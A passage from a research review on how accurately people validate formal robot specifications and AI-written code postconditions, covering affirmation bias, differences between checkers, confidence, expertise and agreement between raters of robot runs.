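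The effect sizes allow only a rough bound on how accurately people judged faulty specifications. Half the cases were sound and overall accuracy was 45%, so the accuracies on sound and faulty specifications add up to about 90%. Accuracy on the sound ones was above 50%, so accuracy on the faulty ones was below about 40%. We can't calculate how often people approved faulty specifications from these figures, because some of the wrong answers were rejections for the wrong reason.

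The answer options could also have produced part of this pattern. A checker who tossed a coin to approve or reject, then tossed again to pick the reason for each rejection, would be right on 50% of sound specifications and 25% of faulty ones. This checker would appear to have an affirmation bias without favouring approval. If the checker also knew the answer in 12% of cases, the scores would be 56% and 34%, with an overall accuracy of 45%. These scores would fit the bounds above, so the effect sizes alone don't establish that people leaned towards approval.

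Siu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the trace-matching data from Greenman and colleagues' LTL study. They counted right and wrong answers separately for runs that satisfied the formula and runs that violated it. Participants were right significantly more often than wrong in every comparison except the one for violating runs in the 2022 round. Violating runs also seemed harder than satisfying runs for the 2021 class.

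This is weak support. The 2022 round had only 11 students, and a group that small can easily fail to show a significant difference. One result being significant and another not also doesn't prove that the two differ. The 2023 participants were wrong significantly more often than right on specifications that permitted a loss, but the 2022 students were not, even on violating runs.

In the 2024 experiment, whether a specification was sound had no significant effect on accuracy. This could mean the bias towards approval disappears when people have only two answers to choose from, but the experiment was poorly suited to detecting it. It produced about 430 usable answers on ten specifications, compared with 1,860 answers on 60 in 2023. With so few specifications, a single unusual one can distort the comparison. Only 32% of participants were right about the hardest one, which would lower the average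 for a group of five specifications by about seven points. Most participants also had to draw three winning routes before approving but only one losing route before rejecting, and the extra work may have weakened any bias towards approval.

No independent group seems to have published a replication of either experiment by October 2026. The closest recent parallel comes from software engineering. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 people who could read Python, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an English description and code that they were told to assume was correct. Each function also had an AI-written postcondition, a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. Participants judged whether each postcondition was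 correct, and the researchers balanced correct and incorrect ones.

Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions (a false rejection rate of 26%) but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones (a miss rate of 51%). They approved about 62% of the postconditions when half were correct. There were only two possible answers, so the answer options can't explain this gap, though they might explain the one in the 2023 study. This result is therefore the clearest evidence that checkers lean towards approval, although it doesn't come from robotics.

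However, Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether explanatory comments help, and noticed the gap only when they began analysing the data. The gap also varied greatly between functions. For one function, 92% of participants recognised the correct postcondition as correct, and 10% recognised the incorrect one as incorrect. For another, which deals with matching parentheses, the figures were 18% and 82%, so participants mostly rejected the correct postcondition and caught the incorrect one.

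The faults also differ from those in the robot experiments. Kaufman and colleagues called a postcondition incorrect if it ruled out at least one right result, whereas the faulty specifications in the capture-the-flag experiments mostly permitted a wrong one. Kaufman and colleagues counted a postcondition that permitted wrong results as correct but incomplete. Participants also rated how complete each postcondition was. For the correct ones, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with how many deliberately inserted bugs the postcondition could catch. This result is more relevant to safety, and it suggests that people are only slightly able to judge how much a specification leaves open.

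### Why a checker misses the losing plan

Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found one. Psychologists call this satisficing, which means accepting the first option that seems good enough.

The 5 by 5 grid shows why checking a specification by imagining one successful route works badly. Of the 34 eight-move routes that satisfy the faulty specification there, 32 lose, so a checker who picked one at random would find the fault 94% of the time. But a checker who asks how a sensible robot would get to the goal thinks of going along the edge, and misses the fault because the two edge routes are the only ones that win.

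One participant in the 2024 experiment avoided this by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged. If the robot couldn't get tagged, the participant then considered whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. On the small grid, this approach leads directly to a square like (2,1).

Hurley and colleagues' data on the routes people drew also suggest that many wrong approvals came from people who understood the formula. In one group, participants drew routes without being told whether these satisfied the specification. When the specification was faulty, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it than people who rightly rejected it. Those who approved it had often found permitted routes that won, but not the permitted route that lost.

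The same result suggests that some participants correctly rejected a faulty specification for the wrong reason, because of a route that it actually forbids. Overall, 34% of the routes in this group broke the specification, some by a single time step and others by failing to satisfy whole parts of it. If such mistakes were also common among the other participants, the 65% overstates how often people understood what was wrong.

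(When the specification was sound, the pattern was reversed, with correct answers more likely to come with routes that satisfied it. That part is almost inevitable. A sound specification permits no losing route, so anyone who draws a losing route in order to reject it must break the specification.)

Stopping at the first winning plan can't fully explain the 2023 result, though. A checker who did this flawlessly would approve every sound specification, reject every one that no plan can satisfy, and err only on those that permit both wins and losses, for a score of at least 50%. Participants averaged 45%, so they must have made other mistakes. Likely ones include misreading the formulas, as people did in the LTL and Freiburg studies, and failing to find a winning plan that exists.

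Siu and colleagues mention two further explanations from psychology: people take longer to process negative statements than positive ones and prefer to avoid the effort, and they tend to stay with whatever is already in front of them. The response times in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment are consistent with the first explanation. Participants took 123 seconds on average when they correctly rejected an incorrect postcondition and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. For correct postconditions, right and wrong answers took about the same time (103 and 108 seconds). But finding a counterexample takes time anyway, so the longer times don't show that participants accepted incorrect postconditions to avoid effort.

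Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where these programmers judged a postcondition incorrect, they worked through an example on which it would fail. In 14 of the 18, the example confirmed a suspicion they already had. So people do use counterexamples, but mostly when they already doubt a specification, and one that looks sensible doesn't make them doubt it.

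The function with the 92% and 10% scores returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect postcondition fails when a shared element occurs twice in the first list. The first list has no repeated elements in either of the two examples in the function's description, so a programmer who tested the postcondition on them would find that it passes both.

Another possible reason, according to Kaufman and colleagues, is that people readily accept suggestions from AI systems, even wrong ones. Their experiment can't separate this from a general tendency to approve, because all the postconditions came from an AI model.

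### Whether real reviewers would do better

Inexperience doesn't seem to fully explain these participants' errors. In the 2023 study, 49 of the 62 had little or no familiarity with formal methods, but the others scored only modestly higher. Siu and colleagues included novices on purpose because they assume that most users of robots won't have this training. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, most participants had a good command of Python, and they still missed half of the incorrect postconditions.

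People can know a notation well and still have little practice at validating specifications. Even formal-methods researchers rarely check specifications by hand, according to Siu and colleagues, so everyone in their experiment was probably new to the task. They suggest that experience of finding ways around rules might help more than experience of writing them. Hurley and colleagues similarly propose testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. Until such people are tested, the results apply only to people who are new to validation.

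*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) is somewhat more encouraging about novices. People with no training in logic used a tool called ASQ-IT to describe the behaviour of a simulated car in a version of LTL for runs that end. Most could express what they wanted and understand the results, and they found the tool easier to use over time. But they read and wrote only short queries and did not have to consider every run that a query permits. Some participants ignored the part of a query that restricts what happens between the start and the end. On the small grid, that would mean checking that the robot reaches the goal but overlooking the clause about the hazard.

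Another objection is that a grid game is much simpler than a real system. Most of the differences suggest that people would be less accurate in real reviews, since real robots move continuously among moving people and vehicles, and their specifications are longer. Siu told MIT News that the specifications in the 2023 experiment were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". Specification length had no significant effect on accuracy in either experiment, but neither included anything as long as a real set of requirements.

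In one respect, however, the 2024 game was harder than it had to be. Hurley and colleagues wrote every rule in terms of grid coordinates, because a rule such as "always stay more than two squares from the red player" would have made the task trivial. On the small grid, a coordinate version of a sound hazard clause would be

ALWAYS NOT (x ≥ 1 AND x ≤ 3 AND y ≥ 1 AND y ≤ 3)

If the last number were 2 instead of 3, the clause would allow three fatal squares. The robot could go up the left side to (0,3), turn right and lose at (1,3). Few people would spot this at a glance, but "distance to the hazard > 0" is visibly too weak in a game where being one square away is fatal. An engineer writing specifications by hand would probably use distances, so the result may be too pessimistic for hand-written rules. It applies better to formulas that a program has learned from data, which often limit raw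 coordinates.

Both experiments also consisted of a single session, so neither tested longer practice, which may well improve validation. Participants in 2024 who drew no routes finished in about 20 minutes on average, and accuracy did not change significantly from the first question to the last. Hurley and colleagues note that the teaching methods they tried usually show strong effects over a semester or more. Similarly, in Vinter's work on Z, years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did.

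Participants also had little at stake, with maximum payments of $50 in 2023 and $35 in 2024. A reviewer who could lose a job or cause an injury might take more care. A miss and a false rejection also counted equally towards payment, as one wrong answer each. In a safety review, a miss usually does far more harm, which should make a careful reviewer more willing to reject. Siu and colleagues suggest testing payments that penalise errors, because people tend to respond more strongly to losses than to gains. More care might not be enough, though, as the people who drew routes in 2024 spent about twice as long on the task but were not significantly more accurate.

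The last objection is that both experiments used an intent that a program could check. They therefore measured how well people work out the consequences of a rule, which a reviewer has to do for any intent. They did not measure how well people recognise a bad outcome when the intent is vague, as with the cyclists mentioned earlier. For this reason, Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures directly to real robot reviews.

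These objections are harder to answer because only a handful of researchers have worked on this question. The 2023 and 2024 experiments came from the same laboratory and shared an author. A later, broader survey of explainable AI research by members of the same group gives its main finding in its title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). In *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025) had students interpret LTL formulas with and without descriptions from an AI model, but this again concerns reading formulas, not validating them.

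Reviewers could do worse in practice than in these experiments because they may see faulty specifications less often. Half of the specifications in the 2023 experiment and half of the postconditions in Kaufman and colleagues' study were faulty. A working reviewer might see dozens of sound specifications for each faulty one, and so come to expect the next one to be sound. Siu and colleagues say it remains to be seen how such expectations would combine with the affirmation bias, and none of these experiments tested people on a long series of mostly sound specifications.

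## How much checkers differ, and whether expertise or confidence shows it

The averages of 45% and 65% would matter less if some checkers were much better than others and an organisation could identify them. The standard deviation of individual scores (the typical distance from the average) was 20 percentage points in the 2023 experiment by Siu and colleagues and 15 points in the 2024 experiment by Hurley and colleagues. But scores on a short test also vary through luck, which could account for all of the variation in 2024.

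### Separating skill from luck

If all 43 people in the 2024 results had been equally good, each with a 65% chance of judging any specification correctly, about four would still score nine or ten on a test of ten specifications, and about four would score four or less. An employer would gain nothing by hiring the top scorers, because the differences in score would be due to chance.

If a checker has a probability p of being right on each of n cases, and the answers are independent, luck alone gives the score a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of p(1 − p)/n. Real differences between checkers add to this:

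observed variance ≈ variance between checkers + p(1 − p)/n

This calculation uses the averages and standard deviations published in the two papers, neither of which includes it. For 2023, the observed variance is 0.20² = 0.040, and luck contributes 0.45 × 0.55 / 30 = 0.008. The remaining 0.032 is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 18 points. For 2024, luck contributes 0.65 × 0.35 / 10 = 0.023, as much as the whole observed variance.

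| | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy (p) | 45% | 65% |
| Cases per person (n) | 30 | 10 |
| Observed standard deviation | 20 points | 15 points |
| Standard deviation from luck alone | 9 points | 15 points |
| Left over for real differences | 18 points | about 0 |
| Plausible range for real differences | 15–23 points | 0–12 points |

The last row is a rough 95% range that allows for the small number of participants. So the 2024 experiment doesn't clearly show whether checkers differ or are all alike.

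Even based on the 2023 figure, very good checkers would be rare. If true accuracy followed a bell curve with a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of 18 points, about one person in twelve would exceed 70%, the top of the range that Hurley and colleagues consider unacceptable for most real uses.

### What else could produce the spread

The 18 points probably reflect more than differences in skill. In 2023, someone who always answered "valid" would have beaten someone who picked answers at random by about 17 points. That gap would reappear on every retest, even though neither person understood the specifications. With two answers and equal numbers of sound and faulty specifications, people who always approve, always reject or toss a coin all average 50%. Such answering habits may therefore have widened the spread more in 2023 than in 2024.

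Offering two answers instead of three also brings scores closer together, because guessing makes up more of everyone's score. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the 18-point spread from 2023 would shrink to about 14 points on a two-answer test. That is still slightly above the plausible range for 2024, so the number of options probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two years.

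Disengaged participants are a smaller problem. Siu and colleagues reported no exclusions. Hurley and colleagues excluded about one in six participants in 2024. If that share of Siu's participants had simply guessed, scores among the others would have a spread of about 19 points, so guessing can't explain the spread. The 2024 exclusions may have removed some real differences. If the eight people who gave up would have scored about 50%, keeping them would have added differences of about 5 points, though these would reflect effort more than ability.

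The cases varied in difficulty, but the formula treats them as equally difficult. In 2023 each person received a random half of the 60 cases, so some people got a harder test than others. The formula already includes this variation as luck, and slightly overstates it because nobody saw the same case twice. In 2024 everyone judged the same ten specifications, and luck has a little less influence than the formula implies when a fixed test mixes easy and hard questions. Only 32% of participants were right about the hardest specification. After allowing for this and for moderate variation in difficulty among the other nine, real differences of about 3 to 5 points are possible.

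Each participant took part only once, so neither experiment can show whether someone who scored well would do so again, and someone who scored badly may just have been tired that day. In research on driver assistance, *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* (2015) examined how consistently experts repeat their ratings, using 15 experts and 49 untrained drivers. Nobody seems to have examined this for people who validate specifications.

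### How long a test would have to be

An organisation needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m² cases to estimate one checker's accuracy, p, to within a margin m with 95% confidence. The table applies this formula to a checker who is right 65% of the time. The testing times assume two minutes per case, roughly the pace of the 2024 participants who drew no routes.

| Cases | Margin of error | Testing time |
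| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | ±30 points | 20 minutes |
| 30 | ±17 points | 1 hour |
| 100 | ±9 points | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 350 | ±5 points | almost 12 hours |

Somebody would have to write all of those specifications and know the right answer to each. The checker might also improve with practice or get tired. Estimating a miss rate takes even longer, because only the faulty specifications count. If a checker misses half of them, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points requires about 380 faulty specifications. The test also needs sound specifications, to detect a checker who rejects everything.

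A shorter test can still separate excellent checkers from ordinary ones. Suppose checkers must judge at least 24 of 30 cases correctly to pass. Only about 3% of those with a true accuracy of 90% would fail, and about 6% of those with a true accuracy of 65% would pass. But if one candidate in a hundred has 90% accuracy and the rest have 65%, about six of every seven people who pass will be 65% checkers who got lucky. A second test with new cases would remove most of them.

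### Familiarity with formal methods

Organisations more often choose reviewers by their background. In 2023, Siu and colleagues asked participants to rate their own familiarity with formal methods from 1 to 5 and explain their answers. The researchers lowered some ratings because some participants had counted everyday arithmetic as knowledge of formal logic.

The adjusted ratings correlated weakly with scores (ρ = 0.279, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly). With 62 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.5. Only 13 of them had a rating of 4 or 5, and their scores varied considerably.

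A correlation of this size is of limited use for choosing reviewers. If an organisation picked the fifth of these participants with the most familiarity, they would average roughly 53% on the test, compared with 45% for all participants. If it picked the fifth with the highest scores on a 30-case test, their true accuracy would average about 68%, provided the 18-point spread is real and lasting. (Both estimates assume bell-shaped distributions.) An employer would therefore probably learn more from a short test, despite its noise, than from a CV.

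Participants familiar with formal methods also chose each of the three answers about as often as the others did. The largest difference was in how often they answered that no plan was possible, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment didn't detect greater suspicion of specifications among people who know formal methods, but with a group of 13 it could have detected only a large effect.

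Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of familiarity in 2024, but their experiment had little chance of finding one. Only seven participants rated their familiarity above 3, and the ten-question test was so noisy that it would have greatly weakened any measured correlation. Even if real differences between checkers were 12 points, the top of the plausible range, a correlation as strong as the one in 2023 would have measured about 0.2, below the 0.3 or so needed for significance with 43 people.

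Expertise seems to matter more in easier tasks. In Henkel and colleagues' survey of formal sentence templates, experience of formal logic correlated at 0.65 with the score. Vinter and colleagues had 40 people draw conclusions from single "if … then" rules in Z, and correctness correlated at 0.41 with years of experience and at 0.45 with self-rated expertise. These correlations aren't strictly comparable because the groups were small and very different, but knowing the notation plausibly helps most when the task is mainly to read it.

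Vinter and colleagues' model also suggests that most of the benefit of expertise comes early. On a question that self-described experts would get right 90% of the time, the model predicts about 90% for people who called themselves proficient and 60% for novices. If validation works the same way, basic training would be worthwhile, but insisting on top experts would add little.

Experience doesn't remove every shared error either. In Vinter and colleagues' pilot study, which included experienced software engineers, every participant made the same mistake when translating one simple piece of a specification into English.

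### Education and technical background

The evidence on education is weaker. In the 2023 study, education significantly predicted scores in a regression with several factors (p = 0.014), but its direct correlation with scores was not significant (p = 0.079). Siu and colleagues didn't pursue it further because a category such as "master's degree" covers people with very different training.

The correlation is probably more reliable than the regression. The regression used 30 separate answers from each person, and answers from the same person tend to be similar. Given the spread calculated above, the 1,860 answers contain about as much information about a personal trait like education as 380 independent answers would. Siu and colleagues mention no adjustment for this, and without one the regression would make such traits look more important than they are. The same objection applies to the regression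 result for familiarity (p < 0.001), but familiarity was also significant when each person counted only once.

In the 2024 experiment, education had no significant effect. Among the participants who drew no routes, experience in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) correlated with scores at 0.599 (p = 0.030), but this missed the study's significance threshold of about 0.016. Hurley and colleagues set the threshold that low because they ran the test separately for each of three groups, which made it more likely that at least one result would look significant by chance.

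The small spread in scores is another reason to doubt the correlation of 0.6 with STEM experience. This group had only 13 people after exclusions, and their scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, when we would expect about 15 from luck alone. If most of the variation was luck, STEM experience can't have explained much of it, so the correlation is probably a large overestimate.

STEM experience seemed to matter less in the groups that drew routes. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing routes may have helped people with little technical background catch up, but they note that the group that didn't draw routes had too few such people to test this.

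### Whether confident verdicts are more often right

Confidence might be useful even if nobody can identify good checkers in advance. A checker could decide the clear cases alone and pass the doubtful ones to a colleague. This escalation works only if checkers tend to be less confident in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, is separate from whether confidence is higher for right answers. If checkers are well calibrated, 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are right. But a checker who is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence in every verdict is also perfectly calibrated, and that confidence doesn't help identify the wrong verdicts. Siu and colleagues asked for ratings from "very unconfident" to "very confident" rather than percentages, so their data can show whether confidence was higher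 for right answers, but not whether it matched accuracy.

Participants' average confidence was barely higher when they were right than when they were wrong (d = 0.09). If you picked two participants at random, the first one's average confidence when right would be higher than the second one's when wrong about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness. The difference was statistically significant because it was fairly consistent across people. Comparing averages between people may understate how well each person's confidence separates their own right verdicts from their wrong ones, since some people give high ratings to everything. Siu and colleagues nevertheless call the difference negligible in practice.

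The next table shows how this would affect escalation. Suppose a checker judges 100 specifications, gets 35 wrong, and escalates the 20 they felt least certain about.

| How much confidence differs between right and wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts among the 20 escalated | Error rate among the other 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 7 | 35% |
| As in 2023 (d = 0.09) | about 8 | 34% |
| Hypothetical large difference (d = 1) | about 14 | 27% |

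With the difference measured in 2023, escalating the 20 least certain cases is hardly better than escalating 20 at random. Even with a large difference, more than half of the errors would stay with the first checker.

In the 2024 study, confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group. The result closest to significance came from people who drew routes without feedback (p = 0.040, again above the corrected threshold). Hurley and colleagues consider it promising, and it is plausible that failing to find a route may make people doubt their answer. But that group had 15 people after exclusions, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

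In all three groups, people who were more confident overall tended to score higher, but the correlation was never statistically significant. It was again strongest, at 0.55, in the small group that drew no routes. Confidence was more clearly related to STEM experience, with a correlation of 0.32 for confidence on correct answers and 0.53 for confidence on wrong ones. A manager who chose the most confident volunteers might therefore select for technical background, which has no proven effect on accuracy.

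How easy a format feels is also a poor guide to accuracy. Participants in a 2023 study said they preferred English text to formulas and decision trees, but they were not significantly more accurate with it.

### Confidence among formal-methods experts

The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were highly confident regardless of whether their answers were correct. MIT News reported that they were far more confident than the novices. If a team escalated every verdict rated below "confident", it would escalate very few of these participants' verdicts, even among the wrong ones.

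In the 2023 data, the experts' confidence exceeded that of other participants by much more than their accuracy did. This finding is better supported than Hurley and colleagues' conclusion that expertise breaks the link between confidence and accuracy, which the data don't establish. The link among the other 49 participants was so small (d = 0.123, p = 0.002) that an analysis of 13 experts would probably have missed it. If the experts' confidence had followed their accuracy just as consistently, the expected result would have been about p = 0.12, which is not significant.

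### Professional safety assessors

Auditors, test engineers and safety assessors may be better at validation than formal-methods researchers because they look for ways around rules for a living, but no published experiment seems to have had them validate a formal specification. The nearest evidence comes from car safety.

Galaske, Farid and Bengler, in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, studied how people judge whether a driver can cope when a driver-assistance system fails or reaches its limits. They compared 19 BMW employees who had worked on such assessments with 33 people who had little or no experience with these systems. All of them drove in a simulator with two systems. One steered while the driver's hands stayed on the wheel, then started pulling the car to the right. The other drove by itself until it warned the driver to brake for an obstacle. Each failure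 had a milder and a more severe version. Everyone experienced all four situations twice and rated how disturbing each one was.

Galaske and colleagues expected the assessors' ratings to vary less from person to person, since an expert should come closer to the correct answer. The variation differed significantly in only one of the eight comparisons, which could easily happen by chance. Repetition also affected the assessors about as much as the others. Galaske and colleagues conclude that a company can't use this kind of expert review to get equally dependable results from fewer people.

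The assessors tended to be harsher. Their typical rating was higher in all eight comparisons, and significantly so in three. The same people gave all eight ratings, so the comparisons are not independent. If the tendency is real, it would help in a safety check by countering the bias towards approval. However, the situations had no known correct rating, so the harsher ratings may not have been more accurate. The participants also experienced each failure directly, whereas someone validating a specification has to think of the failure first.

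Assessors who work from written descriptions also disagree. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, they rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability. Together these ratings determine how strict the development process must be, from an ordinary quality process up through levels A to D. For a life-threatening hazard in a situation that occurs on almost every drive, rating controllability one class worse raises the level from B to C, or from C to D.

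*Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) describes how these ratings vary between experts and for the same expert over time. It adds that stricter levels cost more, which gives the industry a motive to rate hazards lower. A professional reviewer of robot specifications might face similar pressure to approve them, and neither MIT experiment tried to reproduce that pressure.

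If scores varied as much as they did in 2023, an experiment would need more than 60 assessors and as many novices to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point advantage for the assessors. But Galaske and colleagues remark that even 20 people with enough experience of controllability are generally hard to find.

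## Agreement between people who rate observed robot behaviour

Researchers usually judge learned controllers by watching what they do. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, report that success rate, the percentage of runs that succeed, is the dominant measure in robot learning, and on a physical robot a person often decides which runs count as successes. People can watch the same run and disagree, even though rating an outcome looks easier than validating a specification. Three of the paper's authors once watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate above the table for a few seconds, put the cup down and tip it over. Two considered the run a failure and the third a success.

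A study with more than one rater can report how often the raters agree. This may be the only evidence of reliability available, because researchers often have no independent record of whether a run was acceptable. Low agreement is a clear warning that the verdicts are unreliable, but raters can also agree on verdicts that are wrong.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of runs on which two raters give the same verdict. It can mislead when most runs get the same verdict, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they aren't watching. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing AI coding tools, gives the formula:

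κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 if they always agree, 0 if their agreement equals the expected agreement, and negative if it is lower.

Suppose two raters watch 100 runs. They both accept 90 of them, each accepts 5 that the other rejects, and they never reject the same run. Their raw agreement is 90%. Each rater accepts 95% of the runs, so by chance they would both accept 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% and both reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, for an expected agreement of 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

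If the two raters both accepted 45 runs, both rejected another 45 and still disagreed on ten, kappa would be 0.80, because they would then be expected to agree on only half of the runs by chance.

If both raters accept every run, kappa is undefined, since the formula divides zero by zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against treating this as perfect agreement. Such ratings provide no evidence about whether the raters would recognise the same failures.

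Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters and allows different people to rate different runs. For times and numerical scores, researchers often use an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) instead. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between runs rather than from differences between raters or random error.

Kappa depends on how many of the runs are bad, just as accuracy does. Suppose two raters each reject 80% of bad runs and 5% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half the runs are bad, they agree on 79% of runs and kappa is 0.58. If only 5% are bad, the same raters agree on 89% of runs, but kappa falls to 0.33. So two studies with different failure rates can report different kappas for equally good raters.

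### Perfect agreement between raters who miss most faults

Two raters can also agree perfectly and both be wrong. In the next table, 20 of the 100 runs are unacceptable, and no rater rejects an acceptable run. Pair A is the pair from the first example. The raters in pair B always give the same verdict.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs both accept | 90 | 95 |
| Runs only one rater accepts | 10 | 0 |
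| Runs both reject | 0 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 1 |
| Bad runs each rater accepts | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Bad runs both raters accept | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Each of the four raters misses 75% of the bad runs. Pair B has a perfect kappa, but its second rater adds nothing because both raters make the same mistakes. Pair A has a very low kappa, but its raters together reject ten of the bad runs. If one rejection were enough to fail a run, pair A would catch twice as many bad runs as pair B.

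Raters who share a camera angle, instructions or habits are likely to make the same mistakes. In Henkel and colleagues' survey, the people who all misread "once R becomes satisfied" would have shown high raw agreement on it. Their error was visible only because the formal semantics defined the right answer, and people rating outcomes usually have no such answer to check against.

### A sharply defined outcome

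The best agreement between raters in recent robot research comes from *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of motorised endoscopes, which are flexible tubes with a camera at the tip. The researchers had an AI coding agent develop controllers that steer the tip through an opening, then tested the controllers on a silicone model and later on windpipes from slaughtered pigs. A run on the silicone model succeeded if the tip passed through the plane of a circular opening, while a run in a windpipe succeeded if the tip travelled from one end to a target at the other.

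An operator or recorder noted the outcome of each run live, and independent reviewers later judged the videos. In the initial review, the videos were shuffled and gave no sign of which controller was running. An external reviewer's ratings matched the live record on all 546 runs that both covered, giving a Cohen's kappa of 1.00. Fleiss' kappa for three sources of ratings was also 1.00.

The published results add up to 224 successes in 546 runs. Random verdicts with the same success rate would have agreed about 52% of the time, so the mix of outcomes doesn't explain the complete agreement. With no disagreements in 546 runs, the true rate of disagreement on similar runs is probably below 0.6%.

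The reviewers also recorded how long each successful passage through a windpipe took. They differed slightly on these times and agreed more easily on whether the tip had arrived. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single reviewer's timing was 0.994 for the first three windpipes and 0.956 for the next three.

The perfect kappa doesn't cover the judgement most relevant to safety, which is whether a run was dangerous. The operator could press an emergency stop when the endoscope moved unsafely, lunged forward or was about to hit the equipment. Reviewers couldn't tell from the endoscope's own video whether anyone had pressed it, so Ng and colleagues counted emergency stops as ordinary failures when comparing the raters. The number of dangerous runs therefore comes only from the live record. Another 16 runs, which all ended in an emergency stop after the endoscope lunged, were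 not scored from video.

The operator also decided when to give up on a run. Four versions of one controller learned only from successful runs, and their failed attempts on the silicone model typically lasted three to four seconds. The best controller's successful runs typically lasted 49 seconds. A reviewer who watches a video that stops after four seconds can only agree that the tip didn't get through. The operator had loaded the controller and so knew which one was running. If the operator sometimes gave up too soon, every rater would have recorded the same wrong failure. We can't tell from the agreement figures whether the early stops were justified, though they may well have been, since an endoscope can go hopelessly off course in four seconds.

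### Graded quality and safety

Many judgements don't have such a clear criterion. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded the quality of a robot's performance in 908 successful runs as high, medium or low. The controllers were models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The engineers' kappa was 0.85, which would mean they disagreed on about one run in ten if the three grades were equally common.

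Their written rubric probably helped, because much of it refers to events that a person can count. When the robot has to move one object near another, for example, a medium grade allows at most one collision, one dropped object and two attempts at grasping. But the rubric's designers decided in advance that one collision was acceptable for a medium grade, and agreement between raters doesn't test that decision.

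Safety scores can be harder to agree on. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) has the clearest recent data on how two raters settled their differences, although its controller steers a language model, not a robot. The controller determines whether the model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. Two volunteers from the researchers' institution first practised on 36 responses and discussed what the rubric meant. They then separately scored 528 other responses from 0 to 3 on safety, adherence to a stated policy, usefulness, factuality and overall quality.

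Li and Shen used fixed rules to decide which responses the raters had to discuss. The raters discussed a response if their safety scores differed by two points or more, or if they disagreed about whether it was acceptable. They discussed 100 responses (19%) and agreed on final scores for them. For the other 428, the researchers averaged the two sets of scores.

Li and Shen also repeated their analysis with each rater's scores alone. The main result was still that a controller using only two of the model's internal signals made worse choices than one with full information. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on which rater you trust or on what the raters agreed in discussion. The raters could share errors, though, because they had worked out the meaning of the rubric together, and a mistaken interpretation from the practice round would affect both sets of scores.

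Raters disagreed on none of 546 endoscope runs, while raters on a different task discussed 100 of 528 responses (19%). These results are consistent with the idea that clear criteria produce agreement, but they are not a controlled comparison because the tasks, raters and scales all differed. The 19% also excludes differences too small to trigger a discussion. To measure the effect of the criterion, a study would have to give raters the same runs with both a vague criterion and a precise one.

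Even success or failure can be hard to judge if the video doesn't accurately show what the robot would do. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tests controllers for a surgical robot without running the robot. A trained model generates videos of what the robot would do on a suturing pad, and people or an automatic classifier judge whether it succeeds. The ICC between the classifier and the human labels was 0.836, at least as high as the agreement between the two human labellers. The two labellers therefore agreed less well with each other than the endoscope reviewers did. The generated videos were also biased towards success in both the human and the automatic evaluations, so two people could agree about a video and both be wrong about the robot.

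In their survey of ways to score robot behaviour, Wan and colleagues distinguish two judgements a rater must make about such a video: whether the task succeeded in it, and whether the real robot would have had the same outcome. A rater who has never seen the real run can only estimate the second.

Some studies publish average scores, which can hide disagreement. In the user study in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, controllers that the AI agent had revised after watching them run averaged 3.97 out of 5, while controllers trained on the agent's first attempt at a motion averaged 3.60. An average near 4 could mean that nearly everyone chose 4, or that half chose 3 and half chose 5. This may not matter much when comparing methods, but it matters for a safety decision because the people who gave low scores may have noticed a hazard.

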